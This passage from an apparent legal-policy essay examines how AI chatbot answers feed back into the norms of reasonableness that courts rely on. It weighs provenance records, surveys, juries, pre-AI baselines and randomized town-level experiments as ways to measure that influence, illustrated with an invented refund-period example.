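Provenance records act on the last step of the loop. A website or court archive could record which passages AI wrote, and developers could leave those passages out of training data. A record made at the time of writing should be more reliable than running a detector later. But even a perfect record has the same limit as filtering in the example of 100 shops, where removing the AI-written pages undid little of the chatbot's influence because the shops really had changed their terms.

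Records would be more useful if they showed when someone had consulted AI, as well as when AI had done the writing. If a judge disclosed in an opinion that they had asked a chatbot about notice periods, researchers could exclude that ruling when studying what judges think independently. Arbel's disclosure requirement would create such records for courts. But landlords and shop owners have no reason to keep them, and many would not remember where they first heard a figure.

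### Fresh surveys and juries

In important cases, Arbel recommends checking a model against surveys, focus groups or tests of real advertisements. A survey can correct the report at the first step and gives a judge something else to rely on at the second. But it is slow and expensive for a government agency. Arbel cites a 2004 estimate of $65,000 for each federal survey. US agencies also need approval before they question ten or more people, and the approval process includes 60 days of public comment. Using models to screen easy questions could free money for surveys on the hard ones.

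A published survey can also lose its value as a test, because later models may learn the results. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* checked for this by asking three models to recall the published results of a 2022 US survey, ten times for each question. The paper notes that this check can't rule out that the models had trained on individual responses. A court or agency that wanted to test several generations of models would have to keep some survey results private.

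Respondents may use chatbots too. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) concludes that this damages the data's authenticity and validity, and recommends checking answers with both human reviewers and automated detectors. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes experiments on detecting and reducing it. If people consider six weeks reasonable but a fifth of respondents copy "four weeks" from a chatbot, the survey average falls to 5.6 weeks. A detector that looks for AI-sounding prose cannot help when the answer is a single number. Interviewing people face to face would make copying much harder but cost more.

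Juries already bring ordinary people into decisions about reasonable conduct, and Volokh suggests keeping human jurors as a safeguard even if AI judges become common. But juries decide very few disputes. In the 2017 figures he cites, they decided at most 0.52 percent of civil filings in the states that reported data, and only 0.05 percent in Kansas. Jurors also generally give no reasons, so others can rarely learn from a verdict what period or precaution the jurors considered reasonable.

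### Checking a model against people it has influenced

Even a careful survey of people answering without chatbots can give a misleading test. In the earlier example, a model that always answered 28 days came to seem nearly right because the community's norm had moved toward its answer. Surveying more people would not expose this, because they would be honestly reporting views the model had helped form. Juries and the human ratings that developers use in post-training have the same problem.

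To judge the model fairly, researchers need an estimate of what people would have thought without it. One source is a baseline from before people used the model. Some baselines already exist. For example, Tobia published answers to 13 questions about reasonable amounts in 2018, before chatbots like ChatGPT. Researchers could check whether people's answers have since moved toward the models'. But baselines become outdated, as models do, and opinion may have changed for reasons unrelated to the models.

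Comparing communities that use AI heavily with similar ones that use it little can separate some of these causes. The figures in this invented example are the number of weeks people consider reasonable for a refund.

| | Before AI | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with heavy AI use | 6.0 | 5.4 | −0.6 |
| Towns with little AI use | 5.5 | 6.1 | +0.6 |

If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, AI lowered the figure in the heavy-use towns by 1.2 weeks, and without AI people there would now consider 6.6 weeks reasonable. A model that answers 5.4 weeks matches today's survey but is 1.2 weeks below that estimate.

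The assumption may be false, because towns that adopt AI early may also have younger or richer residents. AI also affects people who never use it, for example when they buy from shops that copied a chatbot's terms. If this indirect exposure had lowered the figure in the low-use towns by 0.3 weeks, the true effect in the heavy-use towns would be 1.5 weeks. The comparison therefore understates AI's influence, and the error grows as AI spreads.

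Random assignment gives stronger evidence. For a few questions, an AI company could have its chatbot decline to give a figure in randomly selected towns and answer normally elsewhere. Researchers would survey both groups beforehand and months later, then score the model against the later answers from towns that had not received its figure. If survey answers had a standard deviation of two weeks, detecting a half-week difference between the groups would take about 250 people in each under the usual statistical standards. Assigning whole towns would require more people, because neighbors tend to think alike, but it is better for studying a norm that neighbors share.

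Another test would give some towns a figure of four weeks and others a figure of six, both within the range of real practice. If each group's later survey results moved toward the figure it was given, a model's agreement with a survey would be poor evidence that the model was accurate when it gave its figure.

Such experiments are easier with refunds than with criminal trials. Crootof quotes Re and Solow-Niederman's warning that it is hard to experiment where people's liberty is at stake. Randomly choosing which judges see AI advice could lead to different sentences for similar defendants. Researchers could use mock cases instead, though judges may behave differently when nobody goes to prison.

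Even after a perfect experiment, a court would have to choose between two figures. In the heavy-use towns, people now consider 5.4 weeks reasonable but would have said 6.6 without AI. Using 5.4 would make the model's influence part of the law, while using 6.6 would surprise sellers who had planned around what their customers now expect. A purely descriptive standard would favor 5.4 weeks, so a judge who preferred 6.6 would have to defend it on normative grounds, much as Hand did when he held tug owners to more than the custom of their trade.
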